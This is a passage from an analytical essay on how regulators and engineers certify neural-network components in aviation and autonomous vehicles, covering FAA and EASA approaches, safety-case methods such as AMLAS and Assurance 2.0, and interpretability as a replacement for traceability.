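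## What happened when aviation regulators took up neural networks?

Aviation is the nearest thing to a test of the two positions, because its regulators have had to tell companies how to get learned components approved. EASA started first and wrote guidance before it approved anything. It published a roadmap in 2020, guidance on the simplest applications in 2021 and a second roadmap in 2023. The FAA began formal work in about 2022 and preferred to work out its requirements through real projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "top-down" and the American one "bottom-up".

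The agencies differ less than these labels suggest. EASA also decides on early applications one at a time, through special conditions and documents called certification review items. The main difference is that a company applying in Europe can read beforehand what EASA is likely to ask.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA's roadmap starts from the principle that engineers should introduce AI under the existing requirements and methods, "except where they are found to be inadequate". For example, if pilots rely too much on an AI adviser, the FAA wants engineers to treat this as a human-factors problem, as they would with an autopilot, unless AI brings a risk that other automation does not. It also tells them to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a member of the crew. A pilot who thinks of a program as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a person would.

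The FAA splits the approval of a frozen network into two tasks. The first is to show that the trained model, a mathematical function, does what it should, which requires new methods. The second is to implement that function on the aircraft's computers, which the agency calls "entirely traditional".

For the first task, the FAA uses issue papers. An issue paper records a certification question that existing guidance does not settle, along with the answer the FAA and the applicant agree on. In 2024 the agency planned to generalise from several of these papers, publish position papers on particular kinds of use in early 2026, and later turn stable policy into advisory circulars, its usual form of guidance. It gave no date for the circulars.

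### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function was an early test of this approach. A conventional algorithm needs a lot of computation to find the best altitude for a flight, so Collins trained a compact network to do the job. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot.

Collins opened the process with a white paper that covered three subjects:

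- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work;
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and parameter choices;
- test results showing that the trained model meets its requirements.

The third item is ordinary software evidence. The second has no counterpart in DO-178C, which doesn't require a record of the examples a programmer learned from. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how the new evidence could satisfy the airworthiness regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out the method. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment.

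This is best described as a special method under an ordinary rule, as the FAA's roadmap would lead one to expect. The FAA changed no regulation, and Collins kept the usual system of assurance levels. Issue papers are also an old tool, and the FAA's current guidance on them dates from 2014. But an issue paper exists because the standard guidance leaves something open. If DO-178C had been enough, Collins could have followed it as it would for any other level D program, without more than a year of talks about evidence.

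Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that applicants can certify novel machine learning under existing processes if they supply enough data and analysis. The case supports this only for functions that are similarly favourable. The conventional algorithm gives a right answer for every input, as the table did for ACAS Xu, and a poor recommendation does little harm. Collins and the FAA chose the function because it was favourable.

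### What level D leaves out

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) had already concluded that a low-criticality learned system like this one can meet all the objectives of the current airborne standards if certain assumptions about the development workflow hold.

Level D drops most of the objectives that cause trouble for neural networks. Developers still write high-level requirements for the software, trace them to the system's requirements, and test the finished program against them with normal and abnormal inputs. For the cruise-level adviser, one such requirement might be "recommend an altitude within 1,000 feet of the one the reference algorithm would choose". Testers can check that without knowing anything about the network's weights.

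Level C adds low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. Developers have to show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and that the code complies with the low-level ones. The FAA regards the trained model itself as the low-level requirements, so a reviewer at level C would have to show that hundreds or thousands of weights comply with the sentence about 1,000 feet. The FAA calls this link broken, but level D doesn't require anyone to check it.

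Both the 2021 study and the Collins approval concern a level at which the disputed link hardly matters. They are good evidence that learned components need no new paradigm at that level, but almost no evidence about level C and above. If the study is right, the FAA required more of Collins than DO-178C requires of a level D program. One reason was that the FAA and Collins wanted to learn what evidence such a network needs while a mistake would do little harm.

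### Europe's second V

EASA's central concept is learning assurance, a set of planned and systematic actions. These actions justify confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the process of learning from data, and that the resulting component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance on familiar, new and disturbed inputs. Conventional development assurance has the same aim for errors in requirements, design and code, so EASA has applied an existing idea to a new source of errors.

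Engineers usually draw the conventional routine as a V, with requirements down the left side and verification up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, which turns the drawing into a W. For the system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the system, such as a maximum miss rate, and describe the airports, weather and light in which it has to work.
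2. They set requirements for the data, collect and label images, and divide them into sets for training, for comparing candidate models, and for the final test.
3. They choose a type of network and train it.
4. Testers check the trained model on the final test set.
5. Programmers convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
6. Testers check the component on that computer, then the system, then the aircraft.

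Steps 2 to 4 have no counterpart in the conventional routine. The other steps are familiar work with some additions. For example, if the maker later changes the computer or the development tools, it has to analyse which objectives the change affects before it can rely on the earlier approval.

Some of EASA's new objectives apply old principles. Developers must identify the software and hardware they used to train the model, but they only have to qualify this environment (show that it is reliable enough) if they want credit for it in the safety argument. Otherwise they rely on checks of the finished model. Aviation already treats conventional development tools this way. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools that approved organisations use. Such a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

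EASA's objective on generalisation, a numerical limit on how much worse a model may do on new data, is a real novelty. One way to get such a limit is from the test set. If a model has an error rate of $E_{\text{test}}$ on $n$ independent test examples and a true error rate of $E$, then

$$P\left(|E_{\text{test}} - E| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence that the two differ by at most one percentage point, $n$ has to be about 18,400, whatever the size and design of the network. The examples still have to represent conditions in service, and developers may not compare models on this set to choose one, because the chosen model would then look better than it is.

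Developers can also try to get a limit from the training data alone. In that case the inequality has to hold for every network that training might have produced. If there are $M$ of them, the right-hand side grows by a factor of $M$, and the number of examples needed becomes

$$n = \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. A tiny network with 100 weights of 8 bits each has $2^{800}$ possible versions, so it needs about 2.8 million examples for the same one-point limit at 95% confidence. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits needs 1.1 billion. For a tiny network that replaces a slow algorithm, engineers can let the algorithm compute 2.8 million answers. Nobody will label a billion photographs of taxiways for a minor warning function. Tighter theoretical limits exist, but this simple one shows why EASA's objective is easy to meet for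 the Collins type of function and hard for perception.

EASA recognised the difficulty and looked for workable methods. According to EASA, a two-year research project, MLEAP, set out to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project, which covered generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative.

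EASA also asks for explanations that help developers and certifiers understand the model well enough to find its errors, and for explanations that help pilots or controllers understand an output well enough to use it. Where nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures, and so concedes that the second V does not restore what traceability provided.

### From concept paper to proposed rule

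EASA published the second issue of this guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024. It covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's AI scale, which classifies systems by how work is divided between the system and people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, as the cruise-level adviser does. At Level 2 it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Because the scale doesn't measure how severe a failure would be, a Level 1 system can still have a high assurance level if a wrong display could mislead a pilot into a crash.

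Proposed Issue 3, which EASA released on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comments, adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules). EASA describes it as the last concept paper foreseen in its roadmap. The guidance now extends well beyond what EASA had said it would accept at first, which was offline supervised learning (training on labelled examples before the system enters service) with no items at level A or B.

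EASA has started to turn the guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and, according to EASA, should maintain the current level of safety. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, so applicants will depend on concept papers and case-by-case agreements for some time.

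### A new layer between old standards

Neither agency wants to write the technical standard alone. Both take part in a joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, which has worked on ED-324/ARP6983 since 2019. The committee began with a 61-page statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), issued on 30 April. It compared the existing software, hardware and system standards with how developers build learned components, and it ended with a staged plan for a new standard, as AIN's *SAE and EUROCAE ask whether artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2021) reported. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it found that traditional methods are not sufficient "on their own". Both agencies have endorsed the concerns.

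The committee's solution leaves the existing standards unchanged and adds a new unit between them, the machine learning constituent. It consists of one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, and engineers assure it as a single entity. They still use the system-level standards above it to analyse hazards and assign levels, and they still develop the software below it to DO-178C and the electronics to DO-254, the corresponding hardware standard.

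The constituent can contain several items, for example a processor that rescales the camera images, a special chip that runs the network, and ordinary code that turns the result into distances. It can also be part of a single item, such as a small network inside a larger flight-planning program. In both cases, the new standard applies at the point where a requirement would otherwise have to lead to code, and its process produces a finished model description for the programmers.

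This handover needs a check that the old standards do not provide. Suppose developers train a network with 32-bit weights and round them to 8 bits to fit the aircraft's computer. A software tester can confirm that the program computes the 8-bit formula correctly, but that does not show that the 8-bit network detects obstacles as well as the 32-bit one did. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to assess this after integrating the model into the overall software or system.

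Defenders of existing practice can point out that aviation has added such layers before without treating them as a new paradigm. DO-297 did so for integrated modular avionics, in which many functions share the same computers, and DO-178C has supplements for techniques such as model-based development. EUROCAE is drafting another for commercial and open-source software. But in model-based development, an engineer draws the model and can explain how each part serves a requirement. For neural networks, the new layer has to replace that explanation with evidence about data, training and test results.

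The first issue covers only models trained offline by supervised learning and then frozen, and only up to level C or its equivalents in air traffic control. It leaves out information security and human factors. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning and other techniques in a second issue, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate study of the gaps for reinforcement learning with a target date of June 2027. The same page gives AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" as a reason for the group's work, although the frozen models in the first issue produce the same output for the same input.

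### Judging the process or the model

The FAA's main objection is that the draft concentrates on how developers produce a model and covers the resulting model too little. In meetings with industry, the agency has listed six properties that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The right-hand column below applies them to a cruise-level adviser, with invented figures.

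| Property | What the FAA means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | the recommendation differs from the reference algorithm's by 200 feet on average |
| Behaviour | the output inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | what the network recommends if someone enters an impossible weight |
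| Expected error | a statistical measure of the error in prediction | the average difference on new flights is 230 feet |
| Confidence | a statistical assessment of how good the output is | with 99% confidence, fewer than one recommendation in 100 is off by more than 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | how much the output changes when an input changes | one more tonne of weight lowers the recommendation by 300 feet |
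| Data completeness | modelling data cover all valid input values | the data include every combination of weight, temperature and wind that can occur |

Most of these are easy to measure when a reference algorithm exists. Checking the confidence requirement takes about 460 independent test flights with no error above the limit, by the formula for failure-free testing.

There is a good argument for the FAA's emphasis, because the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described means that a carefully documented process does not determine which model ends up in the aircraft. But measuring the model is not enough either. An error rate is meaningful only if the test data were independent of the training data and resembled real operations, and only records of the process can show that. The FAA's list includes data completeness for much the same reason.

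Its definition of unintended behaviour is harder to defend. The definition covers only outputs for inputs outside the operational design domain, whereas structural coverage can expose unwanted functions anywhere in conventional software. If an obstacle detector ignores every grey crate on an ordinary taxiway in ordinary weather, the failure counts as statistical error within the intended behaviour. The measure of expected error will reveal it only if the test data include enough grey crates.

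EASA and the FAA have each departed from conventional practice in areas where the other has stayed close to it. EASA has extended the grading of development rigour to data and training. The FAA emphasises working within existing rules, but it wants numerical evidence about the product that it does not require for conventional software. Its roadmap also proposes a separate industry standard for black-box validation of algorithms, where that is adequate. The agency is studying with NASA whether general properties of a system could replace prescribed objectives altogether.

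Companies would rather have one process. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, warn that applicants may otherwise have to certify twice, at a cost that could keep the technology out of aircraft. In the meantime, they advise developers to meet the stricter requirement on each point. EASA has its own conditions for recognising the standard, which must serve air traffic equipment as well as aircraft, cover the whole path from requirements to the integrated component, and reflect a wide range of real uses.

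### How much harm does level C allow?

The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit to level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. On a large passenger aircraft, the limit keeps learned components out of functions where their errors alone could be catastrophic.

Small aircraft can need a lower assurance level for the same failure, because the level depends on the category of aircraft as well as on the severity of the failure. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that in many general aviation aircraft, a system whose failure would be catastrophic may need only level C. The FAA says in its roadmap that an even lower level, D, may be appropriate for systems that could cause a loss of control in small uncrewed aircraft. A developer could therefore stay within the committee's ceiling and still put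 a neural network in a function whose failure could crash the aircraft.

This follows from the FAA's principle of gaining experience where society accepts more risk, and drones flown over fields are a reasonable place to begin. It also means that the ceiling does not separate harmless functions from deadly ones. Four people in a light aeroplane could die because the new evidence at level C was inadequate, long before anyone agrees on level A. In 2024 the FAA expected that, with focused research, harmonised methods for highly critical frozen models might be possible in three to five years.

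### A standard still in draft

ED-324/ARP6983 was still unpublished in October 2026, when EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The project has run late from the start. The committee's remit called for the statement of concerns within six months, and it took almost two years. In December 2023 members were discussing draft 5B, according to SAE Update (2024). SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. When EUROCAE opened the draft to outside comment that August, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The annual report moved the target to the third quarter, which has also passed. The report of worked examples, which would show companies how to apply the standard, has slipped by a year, to June 2027.

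EASA had worried that the standard might come too late for its own rulemaking, and its November 2025 proposal refers to a draft. The delay is only weak evidence that the technical problem can't be solved, because aviation standards usually take years. EUROCAE expects to publish the first revision of DO-254, which dates from 2000, in 2028, and an update of the supplement on model-based development in 2030.

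## Can a structured safety argument replace prescribed methods?

Some engineers take a middle position between waiting for a new standard and stretching an old one. They keep the established hazard analysis, but where a prescribed list of techniques no longer fits, they let developers justify the system's safety in their own way with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The idea predates its use for neural networks. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), standards or regulations already require safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

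### Claim, argument and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Take the driverless warehouse truck again, with invented figures. Its maker claims that it will stop before it reaches a person in its path in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches, and supports this with three smaller claims:

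| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The truck stops within 2 metres | Brake tests with a full load on wet and dry floors |
| The detector reports a person at least 3 metres ahead in 999 of 1,000 approaches | 3,000 test approaches without a miss |
| The warehouse stays like the one in the tests | A site survey and a procedure for reporting changes |

The argument is that a truck has a metre to spare if it sees a person 3 metres away and stops within 2. An assessor can challenge any step. For example, if the people in all 3,000 test approaches stood upright, the evidence doesn't cover somebody crouching behind a pallet. A list of prescribed methods that only required statistical testing would not expose this gap.

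Like Leveson, Natasha Neogi of NASA treats safety as a property of the whole system. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a 2024 talk to an FAA meeting, she asked engineers to check the component, the assumptions about its surroundings, and whether the two together produce the desired effect. She adapted her scheme of explicit claims, evidence and expertise from a 2007 National Research Council report on dependable software of all kinds, so the middle position does not depend on anything specific to machine learning.

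### AMLAS, from stop sign to safety case

AMLAS, the York method for learned components, turns this idea into six stages. Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. Paterson and colleagues work through it for a network that detects stop signs:

1. **Scope.** Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole car and allocate some to the detector. It must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
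2. **Requirements for the model.** Developers translate these into terms they can train and test for. Here the network must reach a "mean average precision" of 0.90, and keep it in rain, fog and glare and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
3. **Data.** The images have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example they come from Germany, so developers remove signs that don't occur on British roads. They also add synthetic images because they have too few with heavy rain.
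4. **Training.** Developers train many candidate networks, choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs, and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Testers use data that played no part in development and deliberately include hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they can, they also prove that small disturbances won't change the answer.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers repeat the tests on the car's computer, which stores the weights less precisely, and monitor the detector in service.

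A failure at any stage sends the developers back to an earlier one. The example also contains a mistake that shows why it helps to write the argument down. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the network finds). Suppose that a network finds 90% of stop signs without a single false report and never finds the other 10%, however low developers set its threshold. Its average precision is

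$$1 \times 0.90 + 0 \times 0.10 = 0.90.$$

This network meets the stage 2 requirement but not the stage 1 requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to show that meeting the threshold guarantees the original requirements, and AMLAS makes the correctness of the translation a separate claim. A reviewer of that claim could find the mismatch quickly, but someone who only checked that the developers had set a performance target would probably miss it.

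The data requirement is harder to satisfy. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions, each with three or four settings, and ask for images of every viable combination, of which there could be up to 1,728. Showing a 95% detection rate for each combination at 95% confidence would take 59 independent images with no misses, or up to about 102,000 images in total for one type of sign. The list doesn't include snow. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise safety metrics for a model, justify the required properties of the data on safety grounds, and monitor whether the evidence remains valid in service.

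### New methods for the component, old ones for the system

Paterson and colleagues write that established methods for assuring conventional software components "are not applicable to ML components", while McDermid's York team holds that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems. The two claims, from papers that share an author in Radu Calinescu, are compatible because the first concerns individual components and the second concerns the whole system. AMLAS starts with requirements from ordinary hazard analysis and explicitly assumes that this analysis was right. Paterson and colleagues also write that the whole-system approach, with its redundancy, recovery mechanisms and repeated risk assessment, "must be maintained".

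Taken literally, "not applicable" is too strong even for the learned component. AMLAS uses written requirements, independent testing, integration tests and change control, all of which conventional developers would recognise. Its additions mostly concern data and training, and it has no counterpart to tracing each requirement into the implementation.

The method also needs changes for other kinds of learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it to a delivery vehicle that learns by trial and error. There is no fixed dataset to check, so developers write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead. If they train the vehicle in a simulator, the simulator must reproduce real dynamics, a requirement that takes the place of data accuracy. Because the learned controller drives the whole vehicle, its safety requirements are the same as the vehicle's.

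### What a published case can establish

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a demonstrator that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians and brakes for them. The team came from a Swedish research institute, Lund University and four companies. They chose a minimal operational design domain, ran the system in a simulator, and published both the software and the complete safety case. Paterson and colleagues value this as an independent trial and report that Borg's team stressed context, safety requirements and repeating the stages.

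SMIRK is good evidence that people outside York can follow the method from start to finish, but little evidence that a completed case predicts safety on the road, because SMIRK brakes only in simulation and has no accident record to compare with the claims.

Doctors using a prostate cancer diagnosis system in clinical practice met a hazard that its AMLAS safety case had missed: the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. The safety case prompted a review of the hazard analysis, and because it linked hazards to requirements, the developers knew which part of the argument to revisit.

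### UL 4600 and its list of questions

UL 4600, the autonomous-vehicle standard that Koopman originated, makes the safety case its central requirement. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. Developers may choose their own design and methods, but the standard specifies which topics the case has to address, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of pedestrians. Some topics are mandatory, and developers need a reason for leaving out others. They also have to define measurements that will show when a claim no longer holds in service, and submit the case to independent assessment.

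UL 4600 therefore keeps a list, but of questions rather than the techniques ISO 26262 lists. This seems a sensible compromise, because developers who write their own argument can overlook problems they would rather not think about. A prompt about unusual postures would have caught the case of the crouching warehouse worker. But UL 4600 sets no acceptable crash rate and no passing score for a pedestrian detector, so assessors face the same difficulty as with ISO/PAS 8800.

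### Three properties on a runway

The FAA and NASA are considering a shorter set of top-level claims, the Overarching Properties, as a basis for approving software that existing guidance can't cover. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried them on a learned system in an FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The team, from GE companies, had to argue for three properties:

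- Intent: the behaviour that developers have specified is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- Correctness: the implementation does what they specified, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the specified behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft onto the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras feed three separate units, each with a filter that rejects unusual images and a network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. A flight management system combines the estimates and commands the autopilot. The team assumed level A because a failure could be catastrophic. They would apply the three properties to the learned component and could keep DO-178C and DO-254 for everything else.

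Paul and colleagues had the most trouble with innocuity, because engineers can't trace the parts of a network to requirements. They therefore ask for a list of every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and for a requirement that mitigates each one, either in the component or in whatever receives its output. If the list is complete and the requirements work, nothing inside the network can cause unacceptable harm. They concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems. The FAA had already raised this problem of behaviour that nobody can identify in advance, and the new argument defines it precisely but doesn't solve it.

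Much still depends on the design of the safeguard that Paul and colleagues chose. The flight management system has to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If the networks make the same mistake, their estimates agree and the system announces nothing. That is a real possibility, because the network in the study, trained on about 179,000 simulator images, had an error score four to six times worse at night than in other conditions. In the version without a human supervisor, an announcement is useful only if it triggers an automatic response. They present the redundancy as a simple illustration and leave open how to estimate a network's failure probability or test whether its data are representative. Their report is not FAA policy, and its level A label describes the severity of the problem, not a standard of evidence that they reached.

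### The Nimrod objection

A safety case can fail to identify dangers even in a conventional aircraft. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the fleet had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who compiled it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the dangers it was supposed to find.

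The same temptation exists for a network with excellent test scores. Leveson has criticised the usual safety-case diagrams on related grounds (cited in Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). The diagrams show how an argument is arranged, not whether its content is sound, and developers sometimes draw them to document decisions they have already made. A prescribed list can at least force developers to run a test they would not have chosen, but it offers less protection against people who run the test without wanting to learn from it.

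The other main objection is that nobody knows how to add up confidence. Suppose that a case needs 150 smaller claims to be true, and that an assessor is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is

$$0.99^{150} \approx 0.22.$$

If the doubts all have the same cause, the probability could be as high as 99%. The system could also be safe even if a claim is false. The assessor's figures are therefore consistent with almost any level of confidence in the conclusion.

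### Arguing against one's own case

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to answer these objections. They want developers to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and to record them in the case. Developers must then refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the warehouse truck, "all the test subjects stood upright" is a defeater, and the maker could answer it by testing with people crouching. The aim is a case thorough enough that no credible new information would overturn it.

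They also draw on confirmation theory, which judges evidence by how well it separates a claim from its denial. If the truck's detector misses one person in 10,000, it has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 independent approaches without a miss. If it misses one in 1,000, the chance is 5%. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.74}{0.05} \approx 15,$$

so a clean result favours the better detector fairly strongly. An assessor who had thought the two equally likely would now be about 94% sure of the better one, but one who had given it only a 10% chance would be about 62% sure. The method makes disagreements like this visible without settling who is right. It also can't supply a defeater that nobody thinks of, which is a serious limit for a network whose odd failures come as a surprise.

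Chen's team, from the University of Warwick with one co-author at the self-driving company Wayve, recently applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's AV2.0, which uses a single network for the whole driving task. They divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, split those into 15 stages, and break each stage down by people, tools, methods, materials and surroundings. A full case would contain at least 150 subcases, so they propose using spreadsheets and, later, software to draw the diagrams.

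The parts of the safety case that Chen and colleagues publish are mostly about process. The evidence that the testers are suitable is their CVs, backed by a check of their qualifications, and the evidence for monitoring after release is documented techniques, backed by an audit. By the standard of confirmation theory, this evidence is weak, because a company with a dangerous car could produce nearly the same CVs and documents. Chen and colleagues list the kinds of evidence required but give no test results for the car, and they acknowledge that their qualitative criteria are insufficient for complex evidence.

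Near its top, the safety case replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. The case must then establish, as a side claim, that those requirements are complete and correct. Most of the dispute about learned components is about whether this side claim can be established for a network that learned to drive from data, without a full specification.

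## Could interpretability restore the link from requirement to implementation?

A safety case for ordinary software can draw on traceability, the documented links from requirements to code and tests, but those links do not extend to a neural network's weights. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it, might provide the missing links. If engineers could show which parts of a network serve which requirement, they could review the network much as they review a program, and one of the best reasons for a new paradigm would disappear.

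### What the links are for

Suppose programmers had written the taxi warning for "no entry" signs by hand. The system requirement is to warn the pilot early enough to stop. From this, engineers derive a high-level software requirement, for example to show the warning within half a second when a sign is less than 60 metres ahead. They then write a low-level requirement to set a flag if the measured distance is below 60 metres and at least 6 of the last 12 frames showed the sign. A programmer implements this in a few lines of code, and testers try distances of 59 and 61 metres.

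Under DO-178C, developers at level C and above record a link at each of these steps. Reviewers follow the links down to look for missing functions and up to look for functions that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer, to stop alarms in the laboratory, added a line that switches off the warning when the speed reading is zero. No requirement leads to this line, so a reviewer asks what it is for and realises that a failed speed sensor would silence the warning in service. The developers then delete the line or write a requirement for it. This is a derived requirement under DO-178C, and the engineers who assess the system's safety have to see it.

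The links also show developers which lines of code and tests they have to revisit when a requirement changes, for example if the distance rises from 60 to 80 metres.

Anything that replaces these links for a network should therefore meet four demands:

- It is complete. An unwanted function could sit in whatever part of the network has no explanation.
- It works in both directions, from requirements to the network and back.
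- It is stable, which means that the links survive retraining or that developers can rebuild them cheaply. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, point out that any change to a frozen network reopens the entire qualification process.
- Somebody else can check it without having to trust the person who made the links.

These demands concern explanations for developers, assessors and accident investigators, not the separate explanations that EASA wants for pilots and air traffic controllers.

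### Tracing to the data instead of the weights

European aviation guidance currently extends traceability to the data and the learning process instead of the weights, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. A maker links a requirement such as "detect signs in rain" to a requirement on the data, then to the images that meet it, and then to the record of the training run. If the network later fails, engineers can look for a gap in the data. An auditor can also confirm that the delivered model came from the documented run.

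An assessor can check such records easily, and the links from requirements to data survive retraining on the same images. But the records link the data only to the weights as a whole. Almost every image influences almost every weight, so a reviewer who traces one part of the network back to the data arrives at almost the entire dataset. For example, the network that took snow as evidence of a bear would still have contained a snow detector that no requirement mentioned, even if every photograph of a bear had been properly linked to the requirement to recognise bears.

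EASA wants developers to have explanations that at least strengthen the link between input and output, help to find remaining bias, and help to show that there is no unintended behaviour, which is also the purpose of tracing upwards. As examples of methods, it lists images that most strongly activate a given part of the network and maps of the pixels that most influenced an output. It expects research to produce better ones. A pixel map might show that the network relied on the snow in one photograph, but an assessor can't inspect a map for every image the network will process.

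### Rules that connect neurons to a runway

Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, a team from NASA contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, tried to connect the inside of a network to the words in a requirement. Their feature-guided analysis works as follows:

1. People label a few hundred images with features such as "shadow" or "centre line visible".
2. A program runs the images through the network and records the outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer.
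3. A decision-tree algorithm looks for conditions on those outputs that separate images with the feature from images without it.
4. The program keeps conditions that made no mistakes on these images. A rule might be that the centre line is visible if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34.

Engineers can then translate a requirement in words into one about neurons, which gets round the problem that a single pixel has no meaning. TaxiNet, one of the networks tested, estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line. If the requirement is "when the centre line is visible, the estimate is within 1 metre", engineers can replace the first half with the rule and use a solver, like those used on ACAS Xu, to prove that the second half follows. Gopinath's team left such proofs for later work.

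The rules varied in quality. For TaxiNet, a rule with four conditions matched every test image that showed the centre line, and only 7% of its matches were wrong. For the second network, which detected objects in street scenes, the best rule for pedestrians had 25 conditions, matched 35% of the test images that contained a pedestrian, and was wrong in 30% of its matches. A proof that relied on this rule would miss about two thirds of the images with pedestrians. The team used only one rule per feature value, and several together would cover more.

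In the replication study *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) could not obtain the original code, Boeing's TaxiNet benchmark or the retrained street network, so they rewrote the method and tested it on handwritten digits and microscope images of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Their rules were wrong in less than 1% of matches but missed 40% of the digit images and 54% of the lymphoma images that had the feature. With a better lymphoma network, the rules found between 67% and 90% of such images, depending on which portion of the data the network was trained on. Developers would have to extract new rules after each retraining, without knowing beforehand how much the rules would cover.

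Tracing upwards is harder still. Gopinath's team examined a layer of the street network that has almost 800,000 neurons, and the pedestrian rule uses at most 25 of them. The rule doesn't explain what the others do. It also shows only that certain neuron outputs occur when a pedestrian is present, not that the network uses those outputs to make its decision.

### From an explanation to a proof

A stricter approach turns an explanation of the network into a mathematical guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks differed only in their random starting points.

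The researchers first worked out how the networks did it. Each network has an attention mechanism that sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the list contains 50 and 52, the 52 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 50. The network then copies the number with the most attention, so it normally outputs 52.

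There are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 17 million, so a computer can check them all. The explanation makes this unnecessary. For networks of this kind, the researchers could prove that correct answers on certain lists with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on the others, which leaves far fewer cases. Wherever the explanation didn't cover some part of the network, the proof assumed that this part did as much harm as it could. The table shows the average results:

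| Type of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

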